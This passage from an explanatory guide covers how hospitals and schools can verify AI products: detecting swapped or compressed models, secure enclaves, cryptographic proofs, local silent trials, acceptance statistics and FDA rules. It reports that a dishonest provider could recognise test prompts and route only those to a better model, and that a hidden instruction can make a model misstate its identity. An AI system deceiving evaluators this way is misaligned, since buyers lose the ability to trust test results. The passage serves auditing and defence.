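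Compression is especially hard to detect this way. When Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies, a large Llama model lost only 0.3 percentage points on a general-knowledge test, which for practical purposes is within ordinary variation. A small Llama model lost about five points on maths problems. A hospital can't predict from the general-knowledge result how compression would affect its notes, so it has good reason to test with its own recordings instead of relying on a public test.

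The check mainly takes clinician time. Reading 100 notes at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, but reading only those whose facts have changed will take far less. The hospital should also replace some recordings each year and not tell the vendor which recordings are in the set. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise familiar test prompts and send only those to the better model.

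### Comparing outputs statistically

Statistical tests can detect changes that no reader would notice. For Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the question was whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the models Meta had released. The test takes a few steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the opening words of encyclopedia paragraphs.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service under test.
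3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
4. Compare the agreement within each group with the agreement between the groups.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and repeat the calculation, typically 1,000 times, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the quantity in step 4 is

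*D* = (average agreement within group A) + (average agreement within group B) − 2 × (average agreement between A and B)

Suppose two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average, but two answers from different sources share only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources run the same model, *D* should be close to zero. The tester concludes that the sources differ if the measured *D* is larger than 95% of the values computed after shuffling the answers between the sources.

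In simulations with compressed and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), the test detected a median of 77.4% of the altered versions. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. Some flagged services differed from Meta's model as much as another company's model would. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so others can repeat the work.

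Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. With smaller models, it detected a compressed version less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger ones, but if the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed version, the test was no better than chance. They also asked the models what they were. At best, the answers named the model family, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked, so a buyer learns almost nothing from asking the assistant which model it runs on.

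Resellers are a particular concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both answered maths and science tests differently from the official ones. According to the paper, a pass covers only the prompts the tester used and doesn't certify the service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further with 16 models and tries to estimate what share of a reseller's answers comes from a substitute.

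Customers have no trusted copy of a developer's private model to compare with the one they use. They can compare today's answers with last month's, which detects a change but can't establish which model they had to begin with. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues do this by sending a single letter and reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next tokens. Hourly checks cost them $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test and $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions, and detected small changes more reliably than either. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned those probabilities.

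Their 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make it return only one of them. Without a change, three requests with the same prompt would still all return the same word a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³), so the researchers use five such prompts. All five would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks. Hourly monitoring with this method cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

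A hospital can't run these tests on the finished assistant because it only accepts a recording and returns a note. The vendor can, because it rents the model directly, and the tests cost only a few dollars a year, so it has little excuse not to run them. The hospital can ask whether the vendor monitors the model this way and what it does when an alarm goes off. New computer chips can trigger an alarm, as can a new model, and Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a difference and the change in accuracy on coding tasks, so an alarm doesn't mean the product has become worse. The sensible response is to rerun the 100 recordings.

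### Signed results from secure hardware

All the methods so far leave room for a determined provider to cheat. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a secure enclave to close most of that room. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The procedure is as follows:

1. The enclave starts up and issues a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. The signing key can't leave the chip.
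2. The evaluator and the developer check the signature. The evaluator then sends in the test in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
4. The enclave signs a statement that ties the two hashes to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
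5. When a customer later sends a request, an enclave checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash, and signs the answer.

The customer then has evidence that the model that answered is the one that got the score. No document in the hospital's folder provides this kind of evidence.

The prototype ran a small Llama model at fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Using an ordinary processor accounts for a factor of about 22, and the enclave for a further 2.2. Newer graphics chips have their own secure modes, which slow the model much less. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model in one of these modes, handling 64 requests at a time, it produced 3% fewer tokens a second and took 16% longer to begin each answer.

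Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle for small models. Cai and colleagues say the chief barrier is that providers have to offer the service. Apple routinely uses related technology. Its phones check the signed identity of its Private Cloud Compute servers before sending them data. Apple does this to protect privacy, however, and doesn't tie the answers to a safety score.

Customers also have to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, which makes a false result harder to produce but gives thieves more places to steal the model from. Their prototype's enclave was too small for the full model, so they tested a compressed copy, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The enclave can prove that the copy came from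 the original but not that the two behave alike. The signature covers only the model unless the vendor also puts its templates and drug list inside the enclave.

### Cryptographic proof of a score

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, in this case the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

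The developer first translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and publishes a hash of the weights and a key for checking proofs. It then runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that the answer came from weights with that hash. Anyone with the key can check the proofs and add up the score. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

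Proofs are quick to check but can be slow to produce. Producing one took 0.1 seconds for a simple regression and 3.1 seconds for a small image classifier. For a toy language model with 250,000 weights, it took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. That model needs a separate proof for every token, so proofs for a 300-token note would take nearly ten days if the computer made them one at a time. The method has since improved a good deal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 system called zkLLM that needs several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is still too slow for a busy clinic.

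South and colleagues suggest two ways to handle the delay. The provider can answer at once and send the proof later, or customers can challenge only a random sample of answers. If a provider uses a substitute model for a share *s* of its answers, *n* random challenges will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For example, sixty challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that does this for 5% of its answers. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers customers will challenge and, for each challenge, has to prove the answer it originally gave.

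Proofs and enclaves don't improve a bad test. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Even if Ontario had published signed scores for all 20 AI scribes, two recordings would still have been too few to test them.

### What a hospital or school can do now

A hospital can ask for the version record this week and have its 100 recordings ready in about a month. It should ask the vendor to monitor the model statistically and to commit in the contract to giving notice of updates. If the product is a medical device in the US, the hospital can also ask whether the maker and the regulator have agreed on a plan for future changes. It can get a signed or cryptographic result only if the developer and the vendor both support one, so there is little point in making that a condition of purchase yet.

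A school can run a smaller version of the test on its chatbot with 40 questions, half ordinary schoolwork and half requests it should refuse. A teacher can run them in an afternoon at the start of each term and after any update. The teacher should use a pupil's account, because staff accounts may have different filters. A university that rents a model directly and has its own programmers can run Gao's test or the cheaper ones itself.

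If the vendor only fixed a typo in a template, a clean rerun of the recordings is probably enough. If it replaced the model, the hospital should ask for a new evaluation and stop relying on the old error rate in the meantime.

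## Testing the product in one's own institution

Even a new evaluation of version 4.3 would be based on other people's consultations, so the hospital still has to test the assistant with its own doctors and patients. Many hospitals do only part of this testing. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), 61% of US hospitals that use AI had tested its accuracy locally, and 44% had used their own data to check it for bias.

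### Why a good result elsewhere may not transfer

Some of the difference between institutions is arithmetic. Suppose a trauma centre, where 20% of brain scans show a bleed, carefully evaluates software that flags suspected bleeding. It finds a sensitivity of 80%, meaning the software flags 80% of scans with a bleed, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of scans without a bleed unflagged. A community hospital, where 2% of scans show a bleed, then buys the software.

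| Per 1,000 scans | Trauma centre | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 160 | 16 |
| Scans without a bleed | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160 of 240, or 67% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The software is exactly as good as before, but radiologists at the community hospital get about six false alarms for every real bleed, and they may well start ignoring them. Overall accuracy hides the problem. It actually rises slightly, from 88% to 90%, and software that never flagged anything would score 98%. In general,

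share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. A buyer can look up its own prevalence and do this sum before running any test. It works equally well for a bank's fraud alerts.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital, but they often differ. A widely used sepsis predictor did badly when outsiders tested it at a different hospital (see the section on hospitals). Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, list scanners, imaging protocols, patients and reporting habits among the causes of such differences, and advise hospitals not to assume that the vendor's alert threshold is right for everyone. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation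 in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) similarly warns that a score threshold set for a language model at one hospital needs recalibrating on local samples before another hospital uses it. Hospitals may be allowed to adjust a threshold, depending on the product, but retraining a medical device almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review.

### The procedure

The steps below are for the note-writing assistant, but any deployer can follow them.

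1. Define the use and the unacceptable failures. The hospital might limit the assistant to outpatient clinics and name three failures: a wrong drug or dose, a missing allergy, and an invented finding.
2. Draw cases from the institution's own work, at random, across many doctors and weeks. The hospital needs new recordings, with patients' consent, because it never recorded its old consultations. A law firm can use research questions from closed matters, a bank can use old loan applications whose outcomes it knows, and a school can use essays that teachers have already graded.
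3. Write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
4. Run the product silently beside existing practice. Doctors write their own notes as usual and never see the assistant's drafts.
5. Have qualified staff grade blind. Two clinicians compare each note with the recording without knowing whether a doctor or the assistant wrote it, and a third settles disagreements.
6. Check the results for each important subgroup.
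7. Decide whether to accept the product, accept it for some clinics only, send it back for repair or reject it.
8. Monitor it after launch.

Grading the doctors' notes as well roughly doubles the work, but it is worth doing. Doctors also write down wrong drugs, and unless the hospital knows how often, it can't tell whether the assistant makes things better or worse.

Most of the cost is clinicians' time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took a median of 18 minutes to write a scoring guide for one case. At that speed, guides for 200 consultations take 60 hours. Two graders who each read 400 notes at ten minutes a note need another 133 hours between them. At the paper's rate of $100 an hour, the test costs about $19,000. A hospital that can't afford that can grade every note against one short list of errors instead of writing a guide for each case.

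### What silent trials catch

Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery. On images held back from training, it scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the score fell to 0.50 when a research team ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020 without telling clinicians its predictions. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not need surgery.

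The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new cases included and ran a second silent trial on a different group of patients, where the model scored about 0.91. A different group was necessary because the team had used the first one to repair the model, so a good score on that group would have been weak evidence that the model worked.

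No certificate or published benchmark would have revealed this fault, and no child was harmed while the team found it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a simpler preliminary check for imaging software: the developer ships ten sample scans with the model, and each hospital confirms that its installation reproduces the original predictions. This should catch a broken installation, but not a problem caused by differences between the hospital's own images and the samples, so the platform's makers still require a silent run afterwards.

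*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same approach for high-risk uses of language models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is still no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, and that terms and reporting vary widely. A silent trial also can't show what doctors do with the drafts, because the drafts are hidden from them. A tired doctor may, for example, sign a note with a wrong drug in it. After a good silent trial, the hospital should therefore let a few doctors use the assistant for some weeks, with a colleague rechecking their signed notes.

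### An acceptance test, worked through

The vendor claims that 95% of its notes are accurate, meaning free of clinically important errors. The hospital grades 200 notes and finds 180 accurate, or 90%. The difference could be due to chance, or the claim could be wrong for this hospital.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The textbook formula works poorly on small tests. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a common version of it contained the true rate only 72% of the time with 15 cases, and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% throughout. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it is

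[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, this comes to (0.9096 ± 0.0427) ÷ 1.0192, or about 85% to 93%, which excludes the claimed 95%. If the assistant were 95% accurate here, a result this bad would occur in about one test in 375. The vendor may still have been honest, since it may have used clearer recordings or counted fewer things as errors, but its figure doesn't hold for this hospital. If the hospital had checked only 50 notes and found 45 accurate, the interval would have run from 79% to 96%, and the hospital could not have rejected the claim.

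The hospital should set a pass mark to decide whether the assistant is good enough to use. If it wants good evidence that at least 90% of notes are accurate, it can require the bottom of the interval to be above 90%. That takes at least 189 accurate notes out of 200, so 180 is a clear fail. An assistant that really was 95% accurate would still fail about three times in ten, though a larger test would make that less likely. Wrong drugs need their own limit, because a note with the wrong drug matters far more than one with a missing symptom. Even if none of the 200 notes had a wrong drug, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three.

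Smaller gaps need many more cases. If the vendor claims a rate *p*₀ and the true rate is *p*₁, the number of cases that gives the hospital an 80% chance of rejecting the claim is approximately

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

| True accuracy when the vendor claims 95% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 185 |
| 92% | 480 |
| 93% | 1,030 |
| 94% | 3,900 |

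Detecting a gap half as large between a vendor's claim and the product's actual performance requires grading roughly four times as many notes. Few hospitals should grade 3,900 notes to catch a vendor exaggerating by one percentage point, since that difference is unlikely to change their decision.

### Why subgroups need their own counts

If 20 of the 200 consultations used an interpreter and 18 of those notes were accurate, the rate is again 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the assistant could be working very well or very badly for these patients. The hospital needs about 185 interpreted consultations to test the vendor's claim for them as thoroughly as for everyone else. It needs about 435 consultations in each group to show a five-point difference in accuracy between two groups, such as 95% and 90%.

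Kwong and colleagues checked the repaired Toronto model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and took sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup as support for its safety. For girls they reported a sensitivity of 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and the Wilson interval for six out of six runs from 61% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula gives an interval of zero width when every answer is right, however few answers there are.

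Rare groups and conditions call for oversampling. In the community hospital, 1,000 random scans would include only about 20 bleeds, so it makes more sense to pull 200 scans with known bleeds and 200 without from the archive. The hospital can use these to measure sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of alerts that would be right in normal use. Because half the scans in this set have bleeds, 89% of the example product's alerts would be right. To get the 14% it would see in normal use, the hospital has to put its real prevalence of 2% into the formula.

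### Monitoring after launch

A pass applies to the product and the hospital as they were during the test. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after the test between the developer, who tracks changes in the product, and the institution, which checks that the product remains safe in daily use. The paper adds that waiting for complaints and serious incidents probably isn't enough.

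For every note, the hospital should log the product version, template, clinic, draft and signed text. It should also log complaints, near misses, outages and software updates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests reviewing such signals weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, sudden change or update. Doctors' corrections are especially informative. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 200 visits at UCI Health in California in which clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI drafts, some of them to medications and diagnoses. A fall in edits may mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them.

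Somebody therefore has to keep reading the notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health in Wisconsin introduced a note-writing assistant made by Abridge. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Abridge. While fitting the assistant into its records system, the hospital simplified its note template and dropped an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses. Diagnosis coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. Staff found the problem by reviewing 797 visits by hand. They restored the list and retrained the doctors, and accuracy rose to 80%.

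The hospital also had a dashboard and a statistical alarm. In the weeks when the problem surfaced, use of the assistant fell while time on notes and after-hours work rose, but the intervals for all three changes included zero, so the hospital could not have established from these figures alone that anything was wrong. Reading took professional coders 598 hours. UW Health then built an AI coder to take over. Its compliance scores correlated closely with the professionals' (0.97), but it found only about two-thirds of the diagnosis codes they did.

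An AI grader of this kind can also change when its maker updates the model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having it regularly regrade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its grades for those cases change, the grader has changed. Fixed cases become less representative as patients and clinics change, so clinicians should also grade new ones.

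The fresh cases should come from two separate samples. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. A targeted sample of complaints, heavily edited notes and cases from high-risk clinics finds more errors per hour of review, but including it in the estimate would greatly overstate the rate.

Even a modest random sample can support a stopping rule. Say that 2% of notes had serious errors in the acceptance test, and a clinician now grades 50 random notes a month. The hospital pauses the assistant if four or more have serious errors. If the error rate is still 2%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate jumps to 10%, the rule has a 75% chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 94% chance within two. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the rule needs about five months to have an even chance of detecting it. A hospital that wants to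 detect such an increase sooner has to grade more notes each month.

Good grounds for an immediate pause are serious harm to a patient, the same dangerous error recurring from one cause, or a failed rerun of the fixed recordings after an update. Stopping after every wrong drug wouldn't work, because at one per thousand notes, a hospital with 50,000 notes a year would have to stop about once a week. One named person needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and doctors need to be able to write notes without it.

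None of these thresholds is an official standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and still listed as open questions who should monitor, what they should monitor and how often. Institutions also withdraw products for reasons other than safety. Wang and Wang describe a chatbot that a Southeast Asian hospital launched in December 2023 and withdrew in February 2025, after a review found that few people used it and that other systems did much the same job.

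### Institutions without data scientists

Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 2024 that he knew of no American health system capable of the validation needed (Axios, *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024). If even the largest systems couldn't do it, it is unrealistic to expect a 60-bed rural hospital to. But Awais and Rehman set out a minimum that needs no data scientist: collecting representative local cases, comparing the product's output with an accepted answer, checking the main subgroups, and tracking alerts, overrides and disagreements after launch. Testing the note-writing assistant on 50 consultations and recording the results in a spreadsheet would expose a bad product, even if it couldn't confirm a 95% claim.

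Small institutions can also pool results. Four clinics that each grade 50 notes by the same rules have 200 between them. They should still look at each clinic separately. If three clinics find 48 accurate notes each and the fourth finds 36, the total is 180 out of 200, or 90%, but accuracy at the fourth clinic is only 72%.

Software can make pooling easier. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) built a reusable program for running silent trials in pathology and used it at three institutions in New York and Munich, each with its own data systems. The code is public. Each site still had to connect its own records, and the paper does not show how much work the program saves.

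Shared laboratories have a poor record so far. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, proposed a national network to test products before hospitals bought them, and later spoke of about 30 laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024 members were still asking who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. The plan collapsed early in 2025. CHAI's chief executive said hospitals wanted help with monitoring more than with buying, and mentioned one rich hospital that was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That figure is second-hand and the hospital is unnamed, but it suggests that cost is a problem even for rich hospitals. Public funding also looks unlikely, since two senior US health officials wrote in the Washington Examiner's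 *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

The American Heart Association opened a narrower version in October 2025, a laboratory created with the data company Dandelion Health to assess algorithms for heart disease and related conditions. Dandelion can assemble patient records that resemble a particular hospital's population, which Fierce Healthcare's *AHA unveils AI Assessment Lab to validate models for heart health* calls "not exactly local validation". Testing on such records would help with the prevalence problem but would not have found Toronto's file-format fault. Developers pay for the review, so a hospital should ask the same questions about independence as it would about any certificate.

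Government sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try products under supervision, mainly help developers. A small hospital could volunteer as a test site, but it can't send a product there to be evaluated. Hiring an outside assessor is easier. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though a fairly small share are independent assessors. A hospital that hires one should have it test the product on the hospital's own recordings instead of buying another general report.

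### Whether everyone should test

If a hundred hospitals each test the same assistant, they seem to be duplicating work, which certificates are supposed to prevent. In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, says that using outside auditors for every use "becomes unworkable", though it is almost standard for high-risk decisions. Staff who spend 190 hours grading notes also have less time for patients.

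Hospitals should not repeat what a good shared evaluation has already established, such as how well the assistant recognises drug names in clear speech. But the Toronto fault came from one hospital's image files and the Wisconsin fault from one hospital's template, so a shared laboratory would have had no reason to look for either. If the shared evaluation covers 3,000 consultations and each of the hundred hospitals adds 200 of its own, 23,000 consultations are graded in total, compared with 300,000 if every hospital graded 3,000 itself. Banks have less choice because their supervisors expect them to validate the models they use.

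Low-risk tools need much less than the full procedure. If a tool only drafts appointment reminders, it is probably enough for a receptionist to read the first fifty before they go out.

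## Hospitals: device clearance, accreditation and local checks

A hospital's AI products come with different paperwork because US law treats them differently. Software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans is a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to permit its sale. A note-writing assistant usually isn't a device. Many alerts inside the health record, such as those that predict which patients will develop sepsis, have come into use without any outside review, including one that became a well-known disappointment.

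### What FDA clearance establishes

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports that most came through the 510(k) route and that radiology has the largest share. A 510(k) leads to clearance, which has lower requirements than approval, though cleared devices are often called "FDA-approved".

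Under 510(k), a maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. The maker of the brain-scan software might name an older bleed detector as its predicate and submit the new software's sensitivity and specificity on a few hundred archived scans that radiologists had labelled. It would not have to show that patients with a bleed get treatment sooner or survive more often, and the older product's maker probably didn't either.

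A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it goes through De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must use its own evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A hospital can tell which route a device took from its number in the FDA's public database. The number starts with K for a 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for premarket approval.

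The database entry usually links to a summary of a few pages, which gives the intended use, the predicate and the tests. The intended use is the part to read first, because many brain-scan products are cleared only to move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. A hospital that relies on one to rule out a bleed overnight is using it outside its clearance. Next, the hospital should look for the number of test scans, the hospitals and scanners they came from, and the patients' ages.

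The summary often omits these details. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public documents for 903 devices. It found a clinical performance study for only 56% of them, and fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex. Some makers file only a promise to supply the information to anyone who asks, instead of a summary.

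Evidence about how these devices affect patients is much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of using old records. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths, complications or readmissions.

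The true numbers are probably a little higher, since this search could miss a trial in a foreign registry or one whose record doesn't name the product. Some devices don't need such a trial. If software only measures the size of a heart chamber, a hospital can reasonably judge it by the accuracy of its measurements. But a vendor that promises faster treatment for stroke patients is making a claim about patients, and Lunde found almost no trials that test such claims.

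Cleared devices can also be faulty. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. A recall often means a software correction rather than a withdrawal, but the hospital should still search the FDA's recall database before it buys.

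### Change plans agreed in advance

Makers of AI devices usually want to update their models after clearance. By default, the maker decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it files a new 510(k). Otherwise, it records its reasons in its own files and releases the update.

Since late 2022 the law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts:

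1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the brain-scan software on images from two more makes of scanner.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A maker that follows the plan can release the update without going back to the FDA, but it can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

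These plans are good for hospitals on the whole, because the maker must commit to a pass mark before it sees the result. But the software on the ward may no longer be the version that produced the figures in the public summary. The hospital should ask whether the device has a plan, which changes the maker has made under it, and how each new version did against its pass mark.

### Device certificates in the EU

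In the EU, the maker of the same brain-scan software needs a certificate from a notified body. EU device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. The notified body audits the maker's quality management and reviews its technical file, including a clinical evaluation. The certificate lasts up to five years.

The EU system is stricter than a 510(k) in that the maker must justify the device's safety and performance without relying on a predicate. But buyers see less of the evidence, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, and most AI software is neither. A European hospital should therefore ask the vendor for the clinical evaluation. The AI Act's further duties for these products don't start until August 2028.

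### Which decision-support software needs no clearance

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of device law. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from monitors and diagnostic tests.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
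4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The brain-scan software fails the first condition. A tool that warns of drug interactions and cites the guideline behind each warning would normally meet all four. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alarms still can't easily meet the fourth condition, because a nurse with minutes to act can't examine the reasoning.

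Vendors decide for themselves whether their software meets the conditions, and the FDA doesn't issue a certificate confirming this. A hospital should ask the vendor for its written reasoning on each condition. The note-writing assistant usually falls outside device law for a different reason, which is that it counts as record-keeping software, but adding a feature that suggested diagnoses would mean checking again whether device law applies.

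The rules for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are less settled. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper isn't binding, so for now a hospital can't assume that two cleared generative AI products went through the same tests.

### The Epic sepsis model

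Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest American maker of hospital record software, offered a built-in model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it. The model was not an FDA-cleared device, so hospitals had no public summary and relied mainly on Epic's own figures.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. These were the results at an alert threshold within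 Epic's recommended range:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised about seven false alerts for every correct one. Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, went to patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

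Epic objected that hospitals should tune the threshold to their own patients. Tuning changes the balance between missed cases and false alerts, but not the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Differences in prevalence can't explain the gap either, because the measure doesn't depend on how common sepsis is.

The model performed worse in a follow-up at Michigan. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations and reported an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing (0.5), when predictions made after clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it were also excluded. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

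Some evidence is more favorable. In a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about half of 598 emergency patients to a group whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. The pharmacists' involvement may explain some of the difference, since they don't normally follow up on antibiotics for every emergency patient. Still, a model that ranks patients poorly can be useful if the people who receive its alerts respond well.

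When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the new version. Good results at one hospital also don't apply to another hospital's copy, because a copy trained on different patients is in effect a different product.

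Regulation has also changed since the Michigan study. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis product from another company, Prenosis, through its De Novo route. A hospital choosing a sepsis tool today can at least ask why one vendor sought FDA authorisation and another didn't.

### The federal disclosure rule that ends in December

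A federal rule currently helps hospitals find out how an alert in their record software was tested, but it will not do so for much longer. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for record software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

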